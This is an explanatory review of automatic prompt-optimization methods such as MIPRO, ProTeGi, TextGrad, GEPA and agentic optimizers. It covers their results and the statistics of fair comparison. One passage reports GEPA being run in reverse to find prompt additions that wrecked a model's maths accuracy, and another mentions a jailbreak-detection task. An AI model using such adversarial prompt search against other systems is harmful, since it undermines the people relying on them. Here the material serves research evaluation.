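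A surrogate model can only choose among existing instructions. For comparison, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also adapted OPRO, which writes new ones, to programs with several modules. They showed the proposer each module's past instructions with the score of the whole program, as if that module alone determined the score. This assumption is crude but did little harm. On HotPotQA, the OPRO version scored 39.0%, while MIPRO scored 36.8% when it optimized only instructions.

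### What MIPRO gained

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the methods on seven tasks with Llama-3-8B, usually with GPT-3.5 as the proposer, and averaged five runs of each method. ScoNe consists of logic puzzles with negation. HoVer requires finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, and is scored by the share of those articles found. The conditional version of HotPotQA adds arbitrary formatting rules, such as writing people's names in lowercase and ending dates with "Peace!" In Iris, which the researchers ran with and without a misspelling in the prompt, the model identifies flowers from their measurements.

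| Test score (%) | Not optimized | MIPRO, instructions only | Demonstrations only (random search) | MIPRO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA, conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

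MIPRO scores higher than random search over demonstrations on five of the seven tasks, but its lead on HotPotQA isn't statistically significant. On most tasks, good demonstrations account for most of the improvement, and better instructions add a few points. The conditional questions are the main exception, because a handful of examples can't cover all the format rules, so stating them clearly helps more. The researchers had included these rules in the starting instruction for MIPRO to build on.

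MIPRO may have lost to random search on Iris because of overfitting. Iris had only 75 training examples, and MIPRO scored higher on those (98.4% against 95.2%) but lower on the test set. Overfitting doesn't explain the loss on heart disease, where MIPRO also trailed on the training examples (75.2% against 78.4%). Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suspect the starting instruction, which gave no criteria for a diagnosis, so the proposer had to infer them. Heart disease is a yes-or-no task, so the unoptimized score of 26.8% is well below guessing. Part of the rise to 79.2% probably came from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

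### How the optimizers compare

The MIPRO results come from its developers, who used a model released in 2024. In another early comparison, *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were faithful to a document. On 375 test items, MIPROv2, the version that DSPy now includes, scored 85.87%, and an optimizer that only chose demonstrations scored 85.60%, a difference of one item. The uncompiled step-by-step program scored 82.13%, as did the program compiled with COPRO, a simpler optimizer that repeatedly rewrites the best instructions found so far.

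More recent results are mixed. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared three DSPy optimizers on checking claims against tables, tuning only the instructions with 100 training examples. SIMBA, one of the optimizers, finds training questions on which the program's results vary, compares good and bad runs, and adds a rule or a demonstration to the prompt. The table shows accuracy on TabFact, the largest of the four test sets, with 8,609 claims. In the ReAct rows, the model could also run database queries on the claim's table between reasoning steps.

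| TabFact accuracy (%) | Not optimized | COPRO | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, step by step | 77.6 | 76.8 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, step by step | 84.5 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, step by step | 75.5 | 74.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma3-27B, step by step | 78.3 | 78.4 | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReAct | 86.4 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 86.1 |
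| Gemma3-12B, ReAct | 64.9 | 77.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma3-27B, ReAct | 76.3 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 84.0 |

Du and colleagues found that MIPROv2 with step-by-step prompts gained 2 to 5 points with all four models. With ReAct, however, every optimizer made both Qwen3 models less accurate on this test set, so the paper's conclusion that optimization "consistently improves verification accuracy" doesn't hold there. SIMBA gained about 15 points with Gemma3-12B, but that model had started far behind. On another test set, COPRO led Qwen3-32B to use its database tool slightly more often, but the share of successful uses fell from 42% to 12%. Because compiling can make a program worse, users need to check the result on questions the optimizer hasn't seen.

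Researchers still use MIPROv2 as a baseline, as in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), though it is no longer DSPy's newest optimizer. Its "heavy" setting, which *PrefPO* (2026) used, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. According to Manning's *Optimizing prompt instructions*, a chapter of a book on DSPy, many people now consider SIMBA and GEPA the strongest optimizers. GEPA uses both scores and written feedback on failures.

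The evidence for ranking GEPA and SIMBA is weak. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) tested them on writing code that sets up computer infrastructure, and GEPA solved 53.2% of the tasks against SIMBA's 45.2%. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time. GEPA also had help from GPT-5.4 and a system for retrieving reference material, while SIMBA had neither. Each solved tasks that the other missed, 35 for GEPA and 20 for SIMBA.

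### DSPy today

DSPy now has about a dozen optimizers. Its guide to choosing among them, *Optimizers*, suggests starting with plain bootstrapping and moving to MIPROv2 or GEPA if both the instructions and the demonstrations seem weak. The guide also warns that demonstrations tend to overfit the training set, while instructions tend to carry over better to new inputs. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that demonstrations helped most, because Opsahl-Ong and colleagues generally tested on questions similar to those in training.

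DSPy's developers estimate that a simple run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, although a run with MIPROv2 or GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls. Users can reuse the compiled program without paying for another run, and DSPy can save it as a plain-text file so that people can read the new prompts.

### What "self-improving" means here

Khattab and colleagues titled their 2023 paper *DSPy: Compiling Declarative Language Model Calls into Self-Improving Pipelines*. They use "self-improving" mainly to mean bootstrapping, in which a program's successful runs become the demonstrations in its new prompts. The title of the 2024 conference version has "State-of-the-Art" in place of "Self-Improving".

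The process can build on itself to some extent. After one round of bootstrapping, the compiled program can serve as the teacher for another. With $C$ for the optimizer and $\Phi_0$ for the original program, the two rounds are

$$\Phi_1=C(\Phi_0,\ \text{teacher } \Phi_0),\qquad \Phi_2=C(\Phi_0,\ \text{teacher } \Phi_1)$$

On the GSM8K development questions, the one-step program using GPT-3.5 scored 44.0% after the first round and 64.7% after the second. The improved program from the first round produced better examples, which improved the program again. Khattab and colleagues report only two rounds, so it isn't clear how soon the gains would stop.

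The better teacher produces better traces, but the optimizer $C$ collects, filters and chooses among them by the same rules in both rounds. DSPy's standard optimizers change the program but not their own instructions, so they are not self-referential in the way Promptbreeder is.

A variant called MIPRO++ comes closer. It tunes the proposer's settings, including its temperature, whether it sees the data summary and which tip it receives. When tuning only instructions, it scored higher than MIPRO on ScoNe (75.7% to 71.5%) and HotPotQA (39.3% to 36.8%), but slightly lower on HoVer. However, it selects from options that people have listed and doesn't write new tips. The proposer is itself a DSPy program with a signature and an instruction, so an optimizer could in principle rewrite that instruction too, but Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tuned only the settings around it.

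## What is gained when the optimizer reads its own failures?

OPRO, EvoPrompt and MIPRO evaluate a prompt by its score, which shows how often the prompt fails but not why. A program that won't compile and one that prints the wrong number both score 0, even though the compiler's error message for the first might name the line to fix. Since 2023, several methods have given the optimizer model this kind of detail, including what the target model wrote and any comments from the grading software. The optimizer model writes an explanation of what went wrong before it rewrites the prompt.

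In 2023, OPRO gained little from including in the optimizer's prompt questions that earlier instructions had got wrong. But the prompt gave only the correct answers to those questions, which don't show where the target model's reasoning failed.

### Criticism as a "gradient"

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which Ye and colleagues later used as a baseline under the name APO. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors. It shows a model four errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. These reasons are the "textual gradients". For each one, the model rewrites the prompt to fix the problem and writes two paraphrases of the result. The program keeps the four most promising prompts and repeats the process, for a total of six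 rounds.

To find those four without testing every prompt on every example, ProTeGi borrows a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps testing the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of examples it has had, $t$ counts the rounds of testing and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so a promising prompt isn't lost after a little bad luck.

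Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 Turbo on four classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech and fake news. It beat prompts that engineers wrote in one quick pass by an average of 15.3%, but it beat repeated paraphrasing, which ignores the errors, by only 3.9%. Most of the improvement was therefore available without reading any failures. Test scores peaked after about three rounds.

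The criticism could also be misleading. One task was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. The prompt had missed a message that asked for "common child grooming techniques", supposedly for a school project. The model criticized the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt looked for messages about child grooming instead. ProTeGi relies on its scoring step to reject rewrites like this.

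Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the idea to systems with several steps. They modelled it on backpropagation, which traces a neural network's error back through its layers. Suppose one model call answers a question and another evaluates the answer. TextGrad first asks a model how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. It then asks how the prompt should change to produce such an answer:

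$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}}=\nabla_{\text{LLM}}\Big(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Answer},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Answer}}\Big)$$

The notation comes from calculus, but each fraction here stands for a written criticism, and $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ stands for a request to a model to write one. TextGrad then asks a model to rewrite the prompt in light of the criticism, whereas ordinary gradient descent would subtract the gradient from the current value.

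In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote prompts for GPT-3.5 over twelve rounds of three training questions each. The program kept a new prompt only if it did better on validation questions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, which DSPy also reached with eight bootstrapped demonstrations. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy.

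### Where the analogy ends

A small enough step against a numerical gradient reduces the error, but a model's criticism is a guess about what went wrong. It comes with no measured step size, and following it may not help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients a "metaphor" for this feedback.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far the metaphor holds, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. If criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong reference answers should ruin the prompt, but they found no significant drop in test accuracy on any of the three tasks. Training for 100 steps on the same 30 questions didn't cause overfitting either, and when the reference answers were wrong, the resulting prompts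 never led the model to reproduce them.

These results are fairly strong for the simplest version of the method, which always adopts the new prompt. Melcer and colleagues ran it 30 times per setting, enough to detect a large effect about 79% of the time. They did only five runs of the version that checks new prompts on validation questions, which gave them a 12% chance of detecting an effect that large.

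Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly learns general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to avoid a length limit. Such advice hardly depends on the correct answers. Reading the target model's output still helped. On the logic puzzles and the arithmetic, the gradient-like method beat one that asked a model to improve the prompt without any examples. The chain of separate criticisms mattered less. On the logic puzzles, it did better than a single request to rewrite the prompt, but the difference was not significant on the other two datasets.

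One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles contained a false instruction. Some of these puzzles can't be solved completely, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model acting as critic wrongly rejected one such answer and supplied a definite solution instead. The optimizer then added a rule that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This raised accuracy because the target model had been answering "unknown" too often.

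Criticism also becomes less reliable as it passes through more steps. *TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system where one module finds documents and another answers from them. If the search module finds the wrong documents, the answering module may be told to make up for them, even though the search is at fault. A mistake in the answer can also lead to changes in a search prompt that was working well, and criticism can become too vague to be useful by the time it reaches the search module.

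### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with an evolutionary search over all the prompts in a program. Agrawal and colleagues extend the scoring rule to return comments as well as a number. For a program that searches Wikipedia, the comments list the documents found at each stage and those still missing. For code, they can include error messages.

GEPA uses one set of questions for feedback and another, the selection set, for comparing candidates. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for the program. A round of the search has five steps:

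1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on three feedback questions and records the model's reasoning, the scores and the evaluator's comments.
3. An optimizer model reads these records along with the module's current prompt, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt for that module.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three questions and discards it unless the average score rises.
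5. If the score does rise, GEPA scores the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 3 assigns credit more directly than MIPRO, which compares whole-program scores. GEPA's optimizer model can detect from a single trace that the second search query repeated the first. The meta-prompt also includes an instruction to put any "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task into the new prompt, because the target model may not have it later.

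Three questions make a very rough test. If the target model had a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, an edit that changed nothing would still pass step 4 about one time in three. The selection set gives a much better estimate but uses most of the budget. On HotPotQA, a rejected edit takes 6 rollouts and an accepted one takes 306, so the budget of 6,871 rollouts allows at most 21 accepted edits.

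*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that an edit can pass the small test without beating its parent on the selection set. It replaces at most one of the three feedback questions with one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. With the same budget, this raised the average selection-set score on six benchmarks. Choosing all three this way improved early progress, but the advantage didn't reliably last.

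### Choosing which prompt to improve

A greedy search always works on the candidate with the highest average, which can trap it if that candidate is hard to improve further. GEPA also gives a chance to candidates that do best on particular questions. Suppose three candidates have these scores on a selection set of three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
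| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Candidate B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA finds the best candidates for each question, which are A for question 1, A and C for question 2, and B for question 3. It then removes C because A dominates it, meaning that A does at least as well on every question and better on one. Among the remaining candidates, the chance of selection is proportional to the number of questions $f$ on which a candidate has the top score:

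$$P(A)=\frac{f(A)}{f(A)+f(B)}=\frac{2}{3},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{3}$$

Greedy search would always pick A. GEPA picks B a third of the time, even though B's average is no better than C's, because B's prompt may contain something useful for questions like the third. This is called Pareto selection. With 300 questions, one candidate will rarely dominate another, so most of the pool can probably still be picked.

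On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA with Pareto selection gained an average of 12.4 points over the unoptimized program. With everything else the same, it gained 6.1 points when it used greedy selection and 5.1 when it kept the four best candidates, as ProTeGi does. About half of GEPA's improvement on these tasks therefore came from how it chose candidates, rather than from written feedback alone.

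GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different modules, taking the better prompt for each module. Merging raised the average score across six tasks by about 1 point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same merge settings for both models.

### From one line to a page of advice

The program for HotPotQA searches with the original question, summarizes what it finds and then writes a second query. The starting prompt for that query didn't mention that a search had already taken place: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

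The prompt that GEPA evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page. According to the prompt, the first search used the original question, and the new query must find documents that the first search missed. The query should not paraphrase the question or repeat known facts, and should draw on a related person, place or work from the summary. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should be about the region. The suggested query, "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", looks as if it came from a training question.

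This prompt is much closer than OPRO's "Take a deep breath" to what a person would tell a new colleague. It also explains how the program works, which GPT-4.1 Mini could not have inferred from the original line. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding detail to a very sparse prompt, and a careful programmer might have written similar instructions at the start.

### What GEPA gained

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. Two of the tasks, HotPotQA and HoVer, involve searching Wikipedia. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise rules about its output, and PUPA involves getting help from an untrusted model without revealing personal information. The other two are maths benchmarks. The table shows test scores with Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights.

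| Qwen3 8B (%) | Not optimized | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

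With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%, a gain of 12.2 points, while MIPROv2 gained 5.6 with a similar number of rollouts. The paper's headline gain of 13 points is for the version of GEPA that merges candidates. Accuracy on HotPotQA rose from 38% to 69%, which accounts for more than two-fifths of GEPA's total gain. Optimizing GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts on all six tasks cost $86.

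Written feedback alone did not produce gains this large. In the same experiments, TextGrad received the same scores and similar comments, though not separate comments for each module. It gained 6.1 points, only slightly more than MIPROv2, which receives no written comments.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10% after GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The model now ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Even a fairly recent model can therefore be very sensitive to its prompt, at least to changes found by searching for the worst case.

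### How fair is the comparison with reinforcement learning?

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, runs the system several times on the same question and compares each score with the average for the group. In its usual form, the advantage of run $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training then changes the weights to make runs with a positive advantage more likely. If all the runs get the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that question, even if the traces contain obvious mistakes.

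GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 points and won on five of the six tasks, losing on AIME 2025. Almost all of its net lead comes from HotPotQA and HoVer, and its lead on the other four tasks averages less than 1 point. On both of these search tasks, GEPA received comments listing the documents that the program had failed to find, while GRPO received only the final score. So the comparison shows that detailed feedback is valuable, but not that changing prompts is better in general than changing weights.

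The claim that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. But nobody could have known at that point that the search would find nothing better, and GEPA's full run took 3,593. Counting full runs, GEPA used about a seventh as many rollouts as GRPO on IFBench and about a sixth as many on average. Neither method achieved much on IFBench. GEPA's prompt scored 1.7 points higher than the unoptimized one on 294 questions, which could easily be luck, and GRPO made the model slightly worse.

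GRPO may have had too little training. Its 24,000 rollouts came from 500 steps, each with 12 runs on each of 4 questions. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They also report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those were training steps, the weights changed only 25 times. GRPO gained 1 point on HotPotQA, while both prompt optimizers gained at least 13, which would be consistent with undertraining.

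Most of the GRPO runs used LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. This could have held GRPO back, so Agrawal and colleagues also trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer. They tried several training settings by hand for both forms of GRPO. GEPA's lead was similar when all the weights were trained, which suggests that LoRA wasn't the main problem, at least for that task.

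Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since rerun GEPA, though not GRPO, as a baseline in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, GEPA gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025 and 2.8 on HotPotQA, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had reported gains of 10 and 31. The two groups evidently set up HotPotQA differently, because the unoptimized score was 63% in the rerun and 38% in the original. The rerun also comes from a paper promoting a rival method, but it suggests that GEPA's largest gain depended heavily on a weak starting point.

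### When the optimizer is an agent

In GEPA, fixed code determines which candidate to improve, how many questions to run and when to test the result. ReASearch, a system by Li and colleagues, leaves these decisions to an agent, meaning a language model that chooses its next action and carries it out with software tools. Chen and colleagues mention two other recent systems, RLMOpt and OEO, that also let the optimizer control the search.

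ReASearch gives its agent one tool that draws a batch of training questions, of any size the agent chooses, and another that runs the target model and returns the full traces. A third scores a prompt on the validation questions but returns only the overall accuracy, so that the agent can't tailor the prompt to individual questions. The agent can also write Python code to look for patterns in the errors, and this accounted for more than 70% of its tool calls in the experiments on prompts and programs.

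The agent keeps notes in a file called lessons.md on what worked, what failed and what to try next. When its context gets too long, it summarizes the history and continues. At the end, it uses the whole record to choose the final prompt or write a new one, and it doesn't have to pick the prompt with the highest validation score, which may just have been lucky. Li and colleagues report that the agent often rechecked promising prompts on more questions and went back to earlier versions after a failed change, although no fixed code required this.

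They compared ReASearch with GEPA using the same number of calls to the target model and averaged three runs:

| Test accuracy (%) | Not optimized | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotPotQA | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

ReASearch is ahead on all four benchmarks, but by less than 2 points on three. Its lead is larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 carries out software tasks on the command line. Failures there leave long records of commands and error messages, so an agent that can analyse them with code may have more information to use than on a maths problem.

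The budgets are equal only for the target model. ReASearch can make many more model calls to study the results between tests, while GEPA follows a fixed routine. Li and colleagues put the cost of a full run at under $20, which they consider comparable to published figures for GEPA. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the notes, the tools and the extra reasoning. A version of GEPA that made more model calls for each diagnosis might close some of the gap.

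## How much of the reported gain survives fair comparison?

An optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring prompt favors prompts that were lucky as well as prompts that are good. Suppose it writes 50 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 100 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

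or 4 points. The best of 50 such scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt will seem to get about 89% right. On new questions it will get about 80% again. The optimizer appears to have gained 9 points, although no prompt is better than any other.

This effect is called selection noise. Quadrupling the number of questions halves it to 4.5 points, while testing 10 prompts instead of 50 only reduces it to about 6 points.

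Most optimizers score all their prompts on the same questions, which helps because a hard batch lowers every score. The noise then depends on how much two prompts' results differ from question to question. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate the gain from luck alone as

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

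where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts' scores on the same question, $n$ is the number of questions and $k$ is the number of prompts compared. The formula is only a rough guide. With a standard error of 4 points and 50 prompts, it gives 11 points instead of 9.

They also simulated the effect using real results. They took the difference between the winning and starting prompts on each question and shifted these differences to average zero. Then they flipped the signs at random, kept the best of $k$ simulated prompts, and repeated this 20,000 times. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a reasoning model, on HotpotQA and on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. SkillOpt is an optimizer that edits a document of advice the model reads before each question.

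| Run | Prompts compared | Questions | Gain during selection (points) | Gain from luck alone: median (95th percentile) | Gain on test questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 (4.6) | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 (9.1) | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 (9.8) | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | 4.4 |

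The GEPA rows use a score that combines accuracy with format and reliability. Two of the runs gained 6 points during selection, but only GEPA's gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and only that gain held up on the test questions.

But passing this check doesn't guarantee a real improvement. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA during selection and then lost 3.2 on the test questions. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The run started from 62% on the selection questions, while the plain prompt scored 82% on the test questions, so the two scores probably weren't measuring quite the same thing.

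### What a fair test needs

A fair test scores the chosen prompt on questions not used in the search. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a gain on such a test. The optimizer compared prompts on 24 research tasks, and the researchers then tested the winner on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than during the search. The new prompt did better on 287 tasks but worse on 147, losses that the average doesn't show.

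Researchers also need to repeat the whole search, because each run can find a different prompt. When Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA twice on MATH-500 with Qwen, the gain was 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second, though the first run had many more failed calls.

Prompts for a commercial model should be compared at the same time. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested the same prompt twice, two days apart, on GPQA's science questions. Its score fell from about 87% to 65%, which they attribute to a change on the provider's side. Anyone who had tested an old prompt on the first day and a new one on the second would have blamed the new prompt for the drop.

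The methods need equal budgets too, because a search that tests more prompts has more chances to find a good one. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gives every method the same starting prompt, task description and limit of 250 model calls. It runs each method three times and compares the results across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. This is a fair way to rank optimizers, but it is weaker evidence of the value of optimization itself, because the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant.", is easy to improve on.

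A simple but stronger baseline is to have a model improve the prompt without showing it any questions. If an optimizer can't beat this baseline, its training questions haven't helped. In one comparison by Melcer and colleagues, the baseline raised accuracy significantly on the science questions and the arithmetic, but not on the logic puzzles.

Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO on GSM8K, 83.9% to 80.2%, meets some of these conditions. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference is

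$$\sqrt{\frac{0.839\times 0.161+0.802\times 0.198}{1319}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap of 3.7 points would occur only a little over 1% of the time, so luck with the test questions is an unlikely explanation. The budgets were also roughly similar. But each score comes from a single winning prompt, and the two research groups used different set-ups. Showing that Promptbreeder searches better would require several runs of both methods in one set-up.

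### Six methods on equal terms

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with newer models. The researchers tested APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style bootstrapping method and their own evolutionary method, PROSE. Each method tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the best prompt on 100 test questions. Each method ran three times on each of four tasks. The table shows the average scores with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. "Plain prompt" means a prompt with no optimization or demonstrations.

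| Task | Plain prompt | APE | OPRO | EvoPrompt | Promptbreeder | DSPy-style | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 75.9 |

Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the plain prompt, which is about what we would expect by chance if optimization had no effect. This isn't evidence that optimization usually does harm, and the average losses on the three unsuccessful tasks were all less than 1 point.

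On HelpSteer2, every method's average beat the plain prompt, by up to 6.8 points, so few of the 49% of runs that failed can have come from that task. The failure rate on the other three tasks was probably closer to two-thirds. But all 18 runs on a task were compared with the same baseline score, and if that score was slightly high by chance, many of them would fail together.

HelpSteer2 was different because it required a structured assessment in JSON, a standard data format. Haiku could write this but answered in prose by default. Every method that scored at least 74 points found a prompt that specified the structure. The other tasks accepted free-form text, which Haiku already wrote well.

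The main weakness of this study is that it used only 20 training questions. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 1% chance of getting all 20 right. With 100 such prompts, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about two in three. Zhang and colleagues accept that 20 is a small number but argue that most practitioners have no more. Their results are therefore good evidence about optimization with very little data, but weaker evidence about searches that use hundreds of questions.

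OPRO and Promptbreeder scored nearly the same under these conditions. Averaged over the four tasks, Promptbreeder led by 0.9 points with Haiku and by 0.5 with Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model. Overall, optimization did slightly worse with Nova Lite, and 14 of the 24 averages for that model fell below the plain prompt's score.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a quick test of whether a task is worth optimizing. Users write 10 to 20 prompts, score them on 20 questions, and optimize only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. The test separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but it doesn't account for selection noise. On 20 right-or-wrong questions, one more correct answer adds 5 points, so the best of ten prompts that are only as good as the plain one would often pass by chance.

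Zhang and colleagues also tested an assumption behind MIPRO, that the prompts in a program need tuning together. They built programs of two model calls, wrote ten prompts for each call, and tested all 100 combinations on 30 questions. On three tasks and two models, the best prompt for one call did not depend measurably on the prompt for the other. Prompts chosen separately scored at most 3.3 points below the best pair. This suggests that searching over combinations adds little in simple programs, though 30 questions are too few to rule out small effects. Zhang and colleagues expect more interaction in longer programs or those with feedback loops.

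### How much does the clever part add?

Even when a method beats the plain prompt, most of its gain may come from generating many prompts and keeping the best. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this by replacing the more elaborate methods with a search much like APE. The search generates each prompt without criticizing failures or building on earlier prompts.

Chen ran this search against GEPA and MIPROv2 on the six tasks from GEPA's paper. The table shows the test scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

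| GPT-4.1 Mini (%) | Not optimized | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Simple search | Simple search's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 83.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 920 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 620 |
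| Average | 50.2 | 56.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 1,761 |

The simple search matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and cost about a third less. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA led by only 0.4 points, 62.5% to 62.1%. Most of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore seems achievable without reading any failures.

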